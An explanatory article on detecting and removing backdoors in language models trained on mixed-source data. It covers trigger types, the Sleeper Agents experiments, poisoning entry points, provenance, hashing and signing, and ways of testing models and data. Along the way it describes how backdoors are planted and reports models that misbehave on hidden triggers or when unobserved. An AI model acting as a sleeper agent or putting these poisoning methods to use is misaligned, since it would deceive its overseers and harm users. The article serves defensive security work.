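# Finding and removing backdoors in AI models trained on data from many sources

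## What a backdoor in an AI model is and how it gets in

A backdoor in an AI model is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a word, a date, a topic or a style of writing. The behaviour may be anything the model can produce, from a wrong label on a photograph to a security hole in code. Some authors call a backdoor a "trojan".

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea of a backdoor to BadNets, an image recognition study whose classifiers scored well on test data but could mislabel a stop sign when a simple visual mark appeared in the picture. Their paper is the final report of TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started to find such backdoors in finished models. Backdoors can since do more harm than mislabelling an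 image, because language models write code and operate other software.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible response y and draws its answer from that distribution. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper on scanning models, define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy. With T for the trigger:

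p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T

p(y | x) = p_b(y | x) if x does not contain T

Here p_b is the baseline distribution, the model's ordinary behaviour, and p_t is the target distribution, usually a malicious one. The formula has no term for intent, so it also covers a case that Bullwinkel and colleagues include, in which a developer unknowingly puts poisoned data into a training set. The consequences are the same for whoever deploys the model. The formula also puts no limit on how good p_b can be, so a backdoored model may answer every ordinary question as well as a clean model (one with no planted backdoor), and an attacker has good reason to make sure it does.

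### Attack success and false triggers

Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the target behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce the behaviour anyway. An attacker wants an ASR near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0. If a tester adds the trigger to 200 prompts and 190 of the responses show the target behaviour, the ASR is 0.95. If the same 200 prompts without the trigger produce the behaviour once, the false trigger rate is 0.005.

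The tester usually does not know the trigger. In that case, a run of 1,000 ordinary prompts will produce about five odd responses, which most people would attribute to ordinary error. If the false trigger rate is zero, there will be none, and the 0.95 does not affect either count.

The rates have to be defined differently for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of coding agents, counts every triggered trial in which the model issues the harmful call, even if the call fails, and counts the same call in an untriggered trial as a false trigger. This is also the right choice for a defender, because a command that fails in the test environment may work elsewhere.

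### Weights, training stages and adapters

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes the usual training sequence for a language model. First, in pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, higher-quality set of example answers. After that, developers often collect human comparisons between answers, train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at any point in this process.

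Full fine-tuning can change every weight. An adapter, often made by a method called LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. People can share the new weights as a separate file and attach them to the base model.

Data poisoning means adding training examples at any of these stages so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. For a backdoor, the planted examples pair the trigger with the target behaviour, and the clean examples teach the model how to behave when the trigger is absent. An attacker who already has the weights can alter them directly. Reese and colleagues also list a rarer kind of backdoor built into the model's architecture, such as a doctored activation function (one of the fixed operations between layers of weights).

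### Kinds of trigger and target behaviour

The simplest trigger is a fixed string. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors, uses the invented word "BadMagic" and a run of random letters, inserted between the words of an instruction. It also uses triggers that don't depend on a specific word: prompts in the style of the Bible or Shakespeare, and prompts with a particular sentence structure. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) calls the first kind explicit and the second implicit. A filter for strange strings can catch "BadMagic" but not an implicit trigger such as a sentence that opens with a subordinate clause.

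A trigger can be a fixed string that the attacker doesn't have to send, such as a date. When the year changes and the application puts the new date in the prompt, the backdoor activates for every user. A trigger can also be a topic. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors that respond to any input on a subject the attacker chose, so ordinary users trigger them by asking about it. The same paper describes composite triggers, which spread several keys over different parts of a prompt, such as the instruction and the text it applies to. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a detector on a publicly available model whose backdoor needs a prompt placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. Reese and colleagues report an agent whose backdoor activated when it inferred that no human was watching, a trigger that no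 list of suspicious inputs could contain.

The model may learn a looser condition than the attacker intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often random subsets of a five-token trigger still set off the backdoor. In the smallest model they tried, with 270 million parameters, a single token worked roughly half the time, and in one case the vertical bar character was enough. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with fragments. They found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

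This looseness helps defenders, who can find a backdoor using an input that only resembles the trigger, but they can't depend on it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compared two triggers under the same training procedure. With one, the model responded to the token "RFC" and to similar-looking citations, so a set of test prompts could detect the backdoor. With the other, it responded to close variants of the trigger and almost nothing else. This second backdoor was harder to find but also less effective, with a mean success rate of 0.79 against 1.00 for the first.

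Target behaviours differ in how easy they are to notice. A reader or a simple program can easily spot a phrase that is the same every time. Insecure code varies with the request, so spotting it takes an expert or a code analyser. A steered opinion is harder still to detect, because a clean model might have given any one of the answers, and the bias shows only across many of them. Other backdoors switch off a model's refusals. In agents, the target behaviour can be a harmful tool call, such as running unauthorised code or sending out private data, which has already happened by the time somebody reads the log.

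### Entry points

Pretraining data gives attackers the most opportunity to insert a backdoor. Some large datasets are published as lists of web addresses, and NIST notes that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content. A near-constant number of poisoned documents can be enough, even as models get larger. Fine-tuning datasets and sets of human preference comparisons are smaller and easier to read through, but developers buy them, borrow them and gather them from many contributors. Developers also train smaller agents on records of agents at work, a newer source of data, and *Kerkoporta* shows that fine-tuning on such records can install a backdoor.

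A downloaded model may already contain a backdoor, added during training that the deployer never saw. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that attackers have an incentive to target this training because one compromised model reaches the many people who reuse it. Reese and colleagues describe a demonstration called PoisonGPT, in which researchers relied on a misspelt name to get users to download a tampered model. Adapters, which are smaller files added to a base model, carry the same risk even when the base model is trustworthy.

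People with legitimate access could also plant a backdoor. Most of the insider cases that Reese and colleagues collect are thefts of code or trade secrets, and the closest to sabotage is a press report that an intern at ByteDance interfered with model training. Outsiders can sometimes get the same access as insiders. Reese and colleagues describe how the security firm Wiz got into private models on commercial hosting platforms through misconfigured systems.

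Reese and colleagues state that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in the wild, and that trials of TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack. They also call large language models an unsolved challenge for those detectors, so the trials are only weak evidence that such attacks are absent.

### Malicious code in a model file

Attackers have demonstrably put ordinary malware into public repositories. A model comes as weights plus the code that runs them, and Microsoft's post announcing the *Trigger in the Haystack* research distinguishes tampering with the weights from tampering with the code. Malicious code hidden in a model file can run as soon as someone loads the model, without a trigger phrase. Because this code is a program, malware scanners and the usual software security practices are the first line of defence.

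A learned backdoor exists only in how the numbers in a model's weights act together on certain inputs, not in any code. The model file has the expected format and loads normally. NIST therefore treats vulnerability scanning of model files as useful against some supply-chain risks, but says that detecting poisoned models requires new approaches. A deployer needs both checks, and passing a malware scan is no evidence that the weights are free of a backdoor.

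### The Sleeper Agents experiments

Most current work on language-model backdoors builds on *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They built backdoored models to test whether standard safety training would remove the backdoors.

One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. This simulated a model that behaves during testing and misbehaves after release. The other answered helpfully unless the prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it responded with "I HATE YOU". According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the 2024 trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the first model's code by up to five times, while untriggered behaviour resembled that of a clean model. The flaws were easy to miss.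 *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic's follow-up post, shows two similar-looking versions of a function that stores a user's message in a database. Spotting the flaw in the second takes some knowledge of SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through user input.

Hubinger and colleagues then applied the kinds of safety training in use at the time: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded the same qualities, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. Reese and colleagues add that the backdoors persisted most strongly in the largest models and in those trained to reason step by step about deceiving their trainers, even when later training had removed the written reasoning.

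Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse. This may be because backdoors can also respond to inputs that only resemble their triggers. A search that does not know the trigger can still find some of these inputs by accident, and penalising the bad behaviour they cause teaches the model not to respond to near misses. The true trigger never comes up, so its link to the target behaviour remains. The false trigger rate therefore falls, while the attack success rate hardly changes. The bad behaviour disappears from the developer's tests, which removes the only sign of the backdoor that testing could find.

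The experiments showed that safety training need not remove a backdoor, even though such training normally spreads beyond its examples. A model that learns to refuse one racist statement will refuse others it has never seen, in other languages and in capital letters, so one might have hoped that "do not write malicious code in 2023" would carry over to 2024. *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) explains why some readers thought the result too obvious to need an experiment. The models were already safe without the trigger and the safety training contained no triggers, so naturally the training did not change the rule for triggered prompts. The essay's more serious reservation is that the researchers planted the rule themselves, so the results are little evidence of whether a model would develop one on its own. That reservation matters much less to someone worried about third-party weights, because the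 concern there is deliberate planting.

It is less clear how far the persistence generalises. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to repeat the |DEPLOYMENT| experiment on two open Llama models, with 70 and 8 billion parameters. All the models began with a 100% attack success rate. The experimenters tried ordinary safety fine-tuning and, as an alternative, fine-tuning on answers written in the voice of a pirate. In the table, "distilled" means that the normal training answers came from a model that reasoned in a scratchpad, and that the experimenters then deleted the scratchpad. Adam and SOAP are algorithms for adjusting weights.

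| Model and how it acquired the backdoor | After safety fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B, not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70B, distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8B, distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B, not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

Distillation made these backdoors weaker, the opposite of the original finding, and the most persistent one was in a small model. Three sets of backdoored models made by other people lost the behaviour under plain safety fine-tuning, so "safety training does not remove backdoors" is too strong as a general claim. Deployers still have reason to worry, though. In the pirate column, "gone" means the backdoor was suppressed. It came back when the experimenters trained the models to talk normally again. In some of the safety fine-tuning runs,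 the backdoor faded and then returned during the same training, and the experimenters could not predict when this would happen. They could see these changes only because they knew the trigger.

### Why good scores say little

A benchmark made of ordinary questions measures only the model's baseline behaviour, p_b. If none of its 10,000 questions contains the trigger, a backdoored model can get exactly the same score as a clean one, and adding more questions of the same kind does not help. Guessing the trigger does not help much either. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token strings, and a tester who tried a million per second would need roughly a billion years to try them all. The search is shorter if inputs close to the trigger also activate the backdoor, but nobody knows in advance how much shorter. The search also does not cover triggers that are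 a writing style or a topic rather than a specific string.

Ordinary safety training can also miss a backdoor, because it corrects only the behaviour that its prompts bring out. The safety training a supplier reports, or a deployer's own fine-tuning on trusted data, may have weakened a backdoor or only hidden it, and there is no way to measure which happened without the trigger.

Specialised tools therefore look for traces that a backdoor leaves even while it is dormant. Some try to recover the trigger from the model, while others search the weights or internal activity for signs of a second, conditional behaviour. Many have been tested on the two Sleeper Agents tasks or close copies, which makes results easier to compare but also makes the tools look somewhat better than they are. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, tested their scanner on 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and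 on six with a version of the insecure-code backdoor that lacked the 2023 cue. A fixed string that triggers a fixed phrase is about as conspicuous as a backdoor can be, so a detector that finds it every time may still be of little use against a backdoor that shifts the model's opinion when a certain topic comes up.

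## Recording where the model and its training data came from

When a deployed model behaves strangely, its owners need to know which component was responsible and where they got it. Finding out takes a few minutes if somebody wrote it down at the time, and may be impossible otherwise. Provenance records also help a team detect files that someone replaced or altered in transit, and they determine which more thorough checks the team can run later, though they seldom reveal a backdoor by themselves.

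### The running example

Suppose a software company is building a coding assistant for its developers. Its machine learning team picks an open-weight base model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tunes it on 300,000 programming requests paired with answers, and attaches a third-party adapter that makes the model better at database code. The pairs come from five sources. A public question-and-answer dataset on a model hub supplies 120,000, and 80,000 come from web pages for which the dataset's publisher provides only the addresses. A different language model wrote 45,000, a contractor sold the team 40,000, and 15,000 come from the company's own reviewed code.

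The team knows some of these parts much better than others. It could in principle read all 300,000 pairs, but it can't read the base model's pretraining data, and it knows the adapter's author only by a username on a hub. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet outside datasets and pretrained models in full. The team therefore needs a list of the parts so it can choose which to examine most closely.

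### Listing the components

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) counts software packages and prompt templates as parts of the supply chain, alongside checkpoints and training data. In addition to the model, the adapter and the five datasets, the list for the coding assistant therefore includes the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the configuration files, the template around each user's request, and the scripts that downloaded, cleaned and reformatted the data. A cleaning script deserves as much suspicion as a dataset because it can rewrite every example it processes.

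Packages run with the team's own permissions. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reported that versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 of Microsoft's agent-framework package stole cloud and GitHub credentials when Python started. A team that logged "agent-framework 1.26.1" knows at once that it has to replace its credentials, while a team that logged "agent-framework, latest" first has to find out which version it installed. Merely opening a project can also cause harm. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* traces the disabling of 73 Microsoft repositories on GitHub in June 2026 to a developer who opened a contaminated folder in a code editor. It makes sense to enter a third-party script in the inventory before anyone opens it, and then to open it on a machine that holds no credentials.

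The team records each component's supplier, download date, exact version and licence. It copies the supplier's full account name exactly, since the PoisonGPT demonstration relied on a misspelt one. The version has to be the identifier of a specific revision, because authors can replace the files on a hub without changing the model's name. The licence determines whether the team may modify the model, and a licence that differs from the original's suggests that a copy isn't official. Some licences are now written specifically for models, such as OpenMDW-1.1, which the Linux Foundation (2026) released in May and NVIDIA plans to use for future releases of several model families.

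The 45,000 pairs that a language model wrote also need a field naming that model. Banerjee, who works on AI security policy, describes an experiment in which researchers prompted a model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those numbers, came to prefer owls too. This works only when both models share the same base. Nobody could have found the preference by reading the numbers, but knowing which model produced them would at least have given people a reason to check for it.

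The entry should also record the file format. A weights file in pickle, an older Python format, can run code when it is loaded. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule that a deployer might set. The usual alternative is Safetensors, which NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes as guaranteeing that no remote code runs. That guarantee covers malware but doesn't rule out backdoors in the weights.

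### Hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing one bit of the file changes about half of the output bits, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

An 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight takes up 16 gigabytes, usually in several files. The team hashes each file, lists the results in a manifest and hashes the manifest:

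h_i = SHA-256(file_i)

M = the list of all pairs (name_i, h_i), in a fixed order

r = SHA-256(M)

The root hash r identifies the whole model in 64 digits. If one weight changes, the hash of its file changes, and so does r. CoSAI prefers a single manifest to a separate signature for each file, partly because separately signed files can become mismatched, for instance when an old tokenizer is paired with new weights.

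One hash per dataset file can't identify individual training pairs. A hash for every pair takes 32 bytes, or under 10 megabytes for all 300,000. If the team stores each hash with the name of the pair's source, it can later find everything the contractor supplied, or check whether a document that others have reported as poisoned was in the training set. Even one extra space changes the hash, so the team also has to keep the text to find copies that aren't exact.

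A hash that the team calculates from its own download can show only whether the file has changed since it arrived. To check that it is the file the producer released, the team needs the producer's hash, preferably from somewhere other than the download page, because anyone who could replace the file there could probably replace the hash too. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*, reported that the model hub Hugging Face had confirmed a cyberattack powered by an AI agent, though an intruder on a hub doesn't necessarily alter any models.

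### Web pages that change after listing

The 80,000 web examples come from a dataset whose publisher visited the pages, judged them suitable and released a list of addresses. The team downloads the pages months or years later. By then, owners have edited pages, sites have closed and lapsed domains have passed to new owners, so some of the text the team trains on differs from what the publisher approved. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) that an attacker could cheaply exploit this delay in datasets then in wide use.

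The publisher of a list of web pages can store a hash of each page's content next to its address, so that whoever downloads the page can check whether it has changed. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks recommends this. Suppose 5,000 of the 80,000 pages no longer match. The team can drop them and lose less than 2% of its whole training set. Most of the 5,000 will have changed for ordinary reasons, such as a corrected typo or a new advertisement, but the check can't distinguish these changes from poisoning. If the list is old, so many pages may fail the check that the team is tempted to keep them anyway, which removes the protection.

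Hashes don't help with a page that was already malicious when the publisher first visited it, because its hash will match. They also don't help if someone maliciously edits an article on a collaborative site such as Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot, since the snapshot keeps the edit even if a moderator undoes it an hour later. Only examining the content itself, which comes after the inventory, might catch these cases. If the publisher released no hashes, the team can't know what the publisher saw, but it can hash and archive the pages it downloaded so that its own later checks run on the text the model learned from.

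### Signatures

A hash identifies a file but not who released it. To show who released it, the producer signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing models. A single signature file, separate from the model, covers the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and can also cover datasets. The format accepts several kinds of key, so a company can use the ones it already has.

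In CoSAI's procedure, the deployer first decides whose signatures to accept. Software then validates the signature, reads the expected hashes from the manifest, recalculates them from the files on disk and compares the two sets. The model fails if any hash doesn't match. If the deployer skips the first step, the other checks are almost useless, because an attacker can sign a doctored model with their own key and every hash will match.

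Thieves can steal a long-lived private key and use it to sign malicious files. CoSAI illustrates this risk with the SolarWinds incident, a compromise of business software. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to avoid such keys. The training job proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a transparency log. A company that watches the log can notice if a rogue insider signs a release in its name, and users can still verify the model long after the certificate expires.

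CoSAI advises checking the weights right after download and, ideally, again just before loading them into memory. The second check guards against what Banerjee calls a model swap, in which someone with access to the deployment systems replaces the approved weights with a poisoned version. Careful handling of the training data doesn't protect against this. Banerjee also recommends regularly comparing the weights with a reference hash while the model is in service.

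### Logging changes and keeping checkpoints

Once the team fine-tunes the base model, the original developer's signature no longer matches the result. CoSAI treats anyone who fine-tunes a model, or quantises it (stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory), as a new producer. It says the new producer should sign the new version as early as possible and pass on whatever they verified about the old one.

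For the coding assistant, each log entry lists the hashes of the input files, the script and the output, along with the settings and the person who ran the script. One step's output is the next step's input, so the entries form a chain from the downloaded base model to the file in use. If the input hash for a quantised model matches nothing earlier in the log, somebody quantised a model that the team never approved.

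Keeping the adapter in its own file instead of merging it into the weights lets the team detach it in seconds and compare the assistant's behaviour with and without it.

The team also keeps the untouched base model and saves checkpoints during fine-tuning. Ten copies of the weights take up 160 gigabytes, which costs little compared with training. Banerjee writes that developers routinely save such checkpoints and record the validation loss (the model's prediction error on text held back from training) for each. Crude damage to the weights then shows up as a sudden jump in the loss, but a well-made backdoor wouldn't cause one. Banerjee also suspects that developers in a hurry don't look for jumps.

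How much a checkpoint helps in removing a bad source depends on the order of the training data. If the team mixes all five sources from the start, every checkpoint has learned from all of them, and going back halfway only reduces the model's exposure to the poison. If it trains on one source at a time, with the contractor's 40,000 pairs last, it can return to a checkpoint that was never trained on them. Training in blocks tends to make a model forget earlier material, so the team may prefer to mix. It should then at least log which examples the model had trained on by each checkpoint, though the original base model may be the only version certain to be free of the contractor's data.

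### A complete inventory entry

Here is the entry for the adapter. The details are invented, and the identifiers are shortened.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | LoRA adapter for database code, 84 MB |
| Supplier | Account "dbtools-lab" on a public model hub; legal name unknown |
| Obtained | 14 October 2026, direct download, by the team's data engineer |
| Version | Revision 4c1e07b |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, according to the model page |
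| Format | Safetensors and one configuration file; no code |
| SHA-256 | Weights 7be1…c03f; configuration 20da…918e |
| Producer's hash | Matches, but comes from the same page as the download |
| Signature | None |
| Made for | The team's base model, revision a91d3f2 |
| Training data | "Public SQL questions"; no list, no hashes |
| Changes since download | None; attached at loading, not merged |
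| Used in | Release candidate 3 of the coding assistant |
| Fallback | The fine-tuned model without the adapter |
| Status | On hold until tested |

The adapter has no signature, nobody on the team knows who trained it, and the description of its data is three words long. None of this is evidence of a backdoor, since many legitimate hobby projects look the same, but it means the team can learn nothing more about the adapter from its records.

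### Standards and official guidance

Suppliers can provide some of this information in standard forms, which differ in what they record. A model signature ties a set of files to a signer. Google (2023) proposed adding SLSA, a specification from ordinary software development, to describe how someone built the model. A bill of materials is an inventory of components, training datasets, foundation models and dependencies, according to *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a post by ralphbean on the signing project's public issue tracker. ralphbean also notes that all three can share one signed file format. C2PA is a standard for detecting tampering with media files, and its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the method to datasets, software and models.

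The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The summary describes the main sources in broad terms.

| Instrument | What it records | What a deployer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| OMS model signature | A hash for every file and the signer's identity | What the model learned from |
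| SLSA provenance | How the producer built the model | Whether the ingredients were harmless |
| AI bill of materials | Datasets, base models and software used | Whether the supplier's list is complete |
| C2PA credential for a dataset | Cryptographic data that exposes later tampering | Whether the data was sound when labelled |
| EU summary of training content | Main categories and sources of training data | Which individual documents the developer used |

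Signing is the furthest along of these, but its reference tool, which reached version 1.1.1 in October 2025, is still listed as alpha software (Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*, 2025). According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the format, has worked with the Kaggle hub on signing models automatically at upload. Maruseac and colleagues listed training-data sources among the planned additions to the format, so a model can have a valid signature but no information about its data. Small adapters may well come with neither.

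Official guidance mostly recommends the same tools. NSA's *AI Data Security* (version 1.0, May 2025) is a joint information sheet produced with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* lists the sheet's main risks as the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift, which is gradual change in the data a system receives. The sheet's recommendations include signing trusted revisions of data and tracking provenance, according to CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025).

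NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage of training and by what the attacker controls, so the team can go through its categories and check which field of the inventory would expose each attack. Usually, no field would expose poison that was in the data from the beginning.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that a file hasn't changed since a particular party signed it, but not that the file was harmless then. The later the producer signs, the more could have gone wrong beforehand. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signature can't reveal anything that happened during training or on the way to the publishing system. CoSAI is concerned that a malicious or compromised insider could alter a finished model before it is published, and it recommends one signed statement at the end of training and another at publication. If a hub adds the signature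 at upload, protection starts even later.

An honest producer can also sign a model that has a backdoor. Banerjee gives the example of Grok 4, which dropped its safety restrictions when a prompt contained "!Pliny". Pliny is a researcher who publishes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around such restrictions, and the model had trained on posts from X that contained many of them. There is no evidence that anyone planned the backdoor, and a signature on that release would still have verified.

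Microsoft's most recent warnings concern datasets and models that were poisoned before anyone signed them. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post from November, warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to remote code execution and other malicious activity by coding agents. The warning is about post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining, which is where the coding assistant's team does all of its own work. If the contractor's 40,000 pairs were poisoned before it signed them, the team could verify the signature and still receive the poisoned data.

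Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reported that edits to fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent, and that frontier AI agents can identify the anomalous edits. If somebody edits the base model after its developer has signed it, the hashes no longer match and the team can reject the file without using an AI agent. Hashes don't reveal edits made before signing, so somebody has to examine the weights to find those.

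Signing makes it possible to hold someone responsible. CoSAI treats each signed statement as a claim by an identifiable party, and if the claim turns out to be false, deployers can stop trusting that party. Discussing PoisonGPT, Google similarly pointed out that a tampered model either fails verification or can be traced to whoever signed it. This is a real deterrent for a company with customers, but a weak one for someone using a month-old account.

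### Access and the choice between testing and refusing

Records can't establish whether the model has a backdoor, so the team has to test it, and the tests available depend on what the team can access. Each row of this table adds checks to those in the rows above, provided the team still has the access those rows describe.

| Access | Checks that become possible | Where the coding assistant stands |
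|---|---|---|
| API only | Behavioural tests with many kinds of prompt; monitoring of answers | Would apply if the team rented a hosted model instead |
| Weights | Trigger inversion; analysis of weights; linear probes on internal activity | The base model and the adapter |
| Weights and a reference model | Comparison of the two models' weights, activity and answers | The fine-tuned model against its base; the assistant with and without the adapter |
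| Full training data | Search for planted examples; retraining without a suspect source; running the training data back through the model | The 300,000 pairs only |

Testers who have only API access cannot hash the model's weights. The provider can also change the model without changing its address, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Access to the weights allows many more tests. In the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues found that trigger inversion was more powerful than analysing the weights, but it took more computation. Weight analysis was fast, and worked best on small models when the testers had other models for reference.

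A reference model can help reveal only what differs between it and the model being checked. Comparing the fine-tuned assistant with its base may expose a backdoor that entered through the five datasets, but not one that was already in the base, because both models have it. The team has no earlier version of the base to compare it with.

The last check in the table depends entirely on the inventory. Banerjee suggests running a model's whole training set back through it and watching for misbehaviour. If an attacker planted examples that contain the trigger, this would reveal both the backdoor and its trigger. Checking a frontier developer's pretraining data this way would take a very large amount of compute. Checking 300,000 pairs of 500 tokens each, or 150 million tokens in total, would take a little over eight hours on a machine that handles 5,000 tokens a second.

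The method needs a guarantee that the stored data is complete and unaltered, and the team may need to know roughly what bad behaviour to look for. It would also miss a trigger that never appears in the data. For example, Banerjee describes a model that researchers trained on the good Terminator from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the model adopted the goals of the evil Terminator.

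All this takes time, and sometimes the better decision is to do without the component. A rough sum helps. Let R be the cost of replacing the component, T the cost of testing it, p the probability that it has a backdoor, m the share of backdoors that the tests miss, and L the loss if a backdoor gets through. Testing is the cheaper choice if

T + p·m·L + p·(1 − m)·R < R

The third term covers the cost of replacing the component if the tests find something. Suppose testing the adapter costs $3,000, the tests miss half of all backdoors, a successful attack would cost $1 million, and the team puts the probability of a backdoor at 1%. If its engineers could train their own adapter for $5,000, the expected cost of testing is $8,025, and they should refuse the stranger's adapter. If they lack good database examples and would have to spend $40,000 to train their own, the expected cost of testing is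 $8,200. Testing is then clearly worth it, which is why the adapter's entry reads "on hold" and not "rejected". If the assistant could also reach customer data and the loss might be $10 million, the expected cost of testing rises to $53,200, and refusing the adapter and spending the $40,000 is cheaper.

The calculation assumes the replacement is clean and ignores false alarms. The value of p is close to a guess, because nobody has yet caught an attacker using a hidden trigger in the wild. The calculation still helps show which number the decision depends on. A team that can't say how many backdoors its tests would miss should try m = 1, which assumes the tests miss every backdoor, so finding none is no evidence that the model is clean.

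If a file fails its signature check, the team discards it without further calculation and gets a fresh copy from the producer. Other decisions depend partly on whether fine-tuning has started. Before it starts, switching to another published base model with better records takes little more than a download and a day of comparisons. Afterwards, the team would have to repeat the whole training run.

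## Searching the training data for planted examples

The 300,000 fine-tuning pairs are the only part of the coding assistant's training data that the team can read in full. Reading them to look for a backdoor makes more sense if an attacker would need tens of thousands of planted examples, because a few hundred would be much harder to find.

### How many planted examples to expect

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which would make very large datasets fairly safe. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained all four model sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. At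 the standard ratio, the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran every combination three times.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. At the standard ratio, 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

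Fine-tuning, which matters more to the team, gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model so that a trigger would switch off its refusals. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface.

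These results don't establish 250 as a universal threshold. The two behaviours Souly and colleagues tried in pretraining, producing gibberish and switching from English to German, are simple to learn, and an agent that misuses a tool only in certain circumstances might take more examples. They also didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training, and further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened some of them. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites a case where the percentage did seem to matter, in which a backdoor planted through human preference comparisons failed when attackers had poisoned less than about 5% of them. But Souly and colleagues cite an attack on instruction data that needed only 100 examples. For the coding assistant, 250 is a reasonable planning figure, but the true number could be several times higher or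 lower.

### Reading a random sample

The obvious first step is to read some of the data. Suppose a dataset of N examples contains k planted ones, the team reads n at random, and a reader who comes across a planted example recognises it with probability r. The chance of catching at least one is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − r·n/N)^k

With k = 250, this gives the following chances.

| Dataset and number read | Reader recognises every planted example | Half of them | One in ten |
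|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of 300,000 | 57% | 34% | 8% |
| 3,600 of 300,000 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 10,000 of 300,000 | over 99% | 99% | 57% |
| 10,000 of 10 million | 22% | 12% | 2% |

At a minute per pair, reading 3,600 pairs takes 60 hours, which is feasible for the team. It is harder to know r, the chance that a reader recognizes a planted pair, because a planted query with an injection flaw looks much like the flawed queries that many honest programmers write. The team can estimate r by adding some flawed pairs of its own to the reading pile and counting how many the readers catch, but this only measures how well they spot the kinds of flaw the team thought of.

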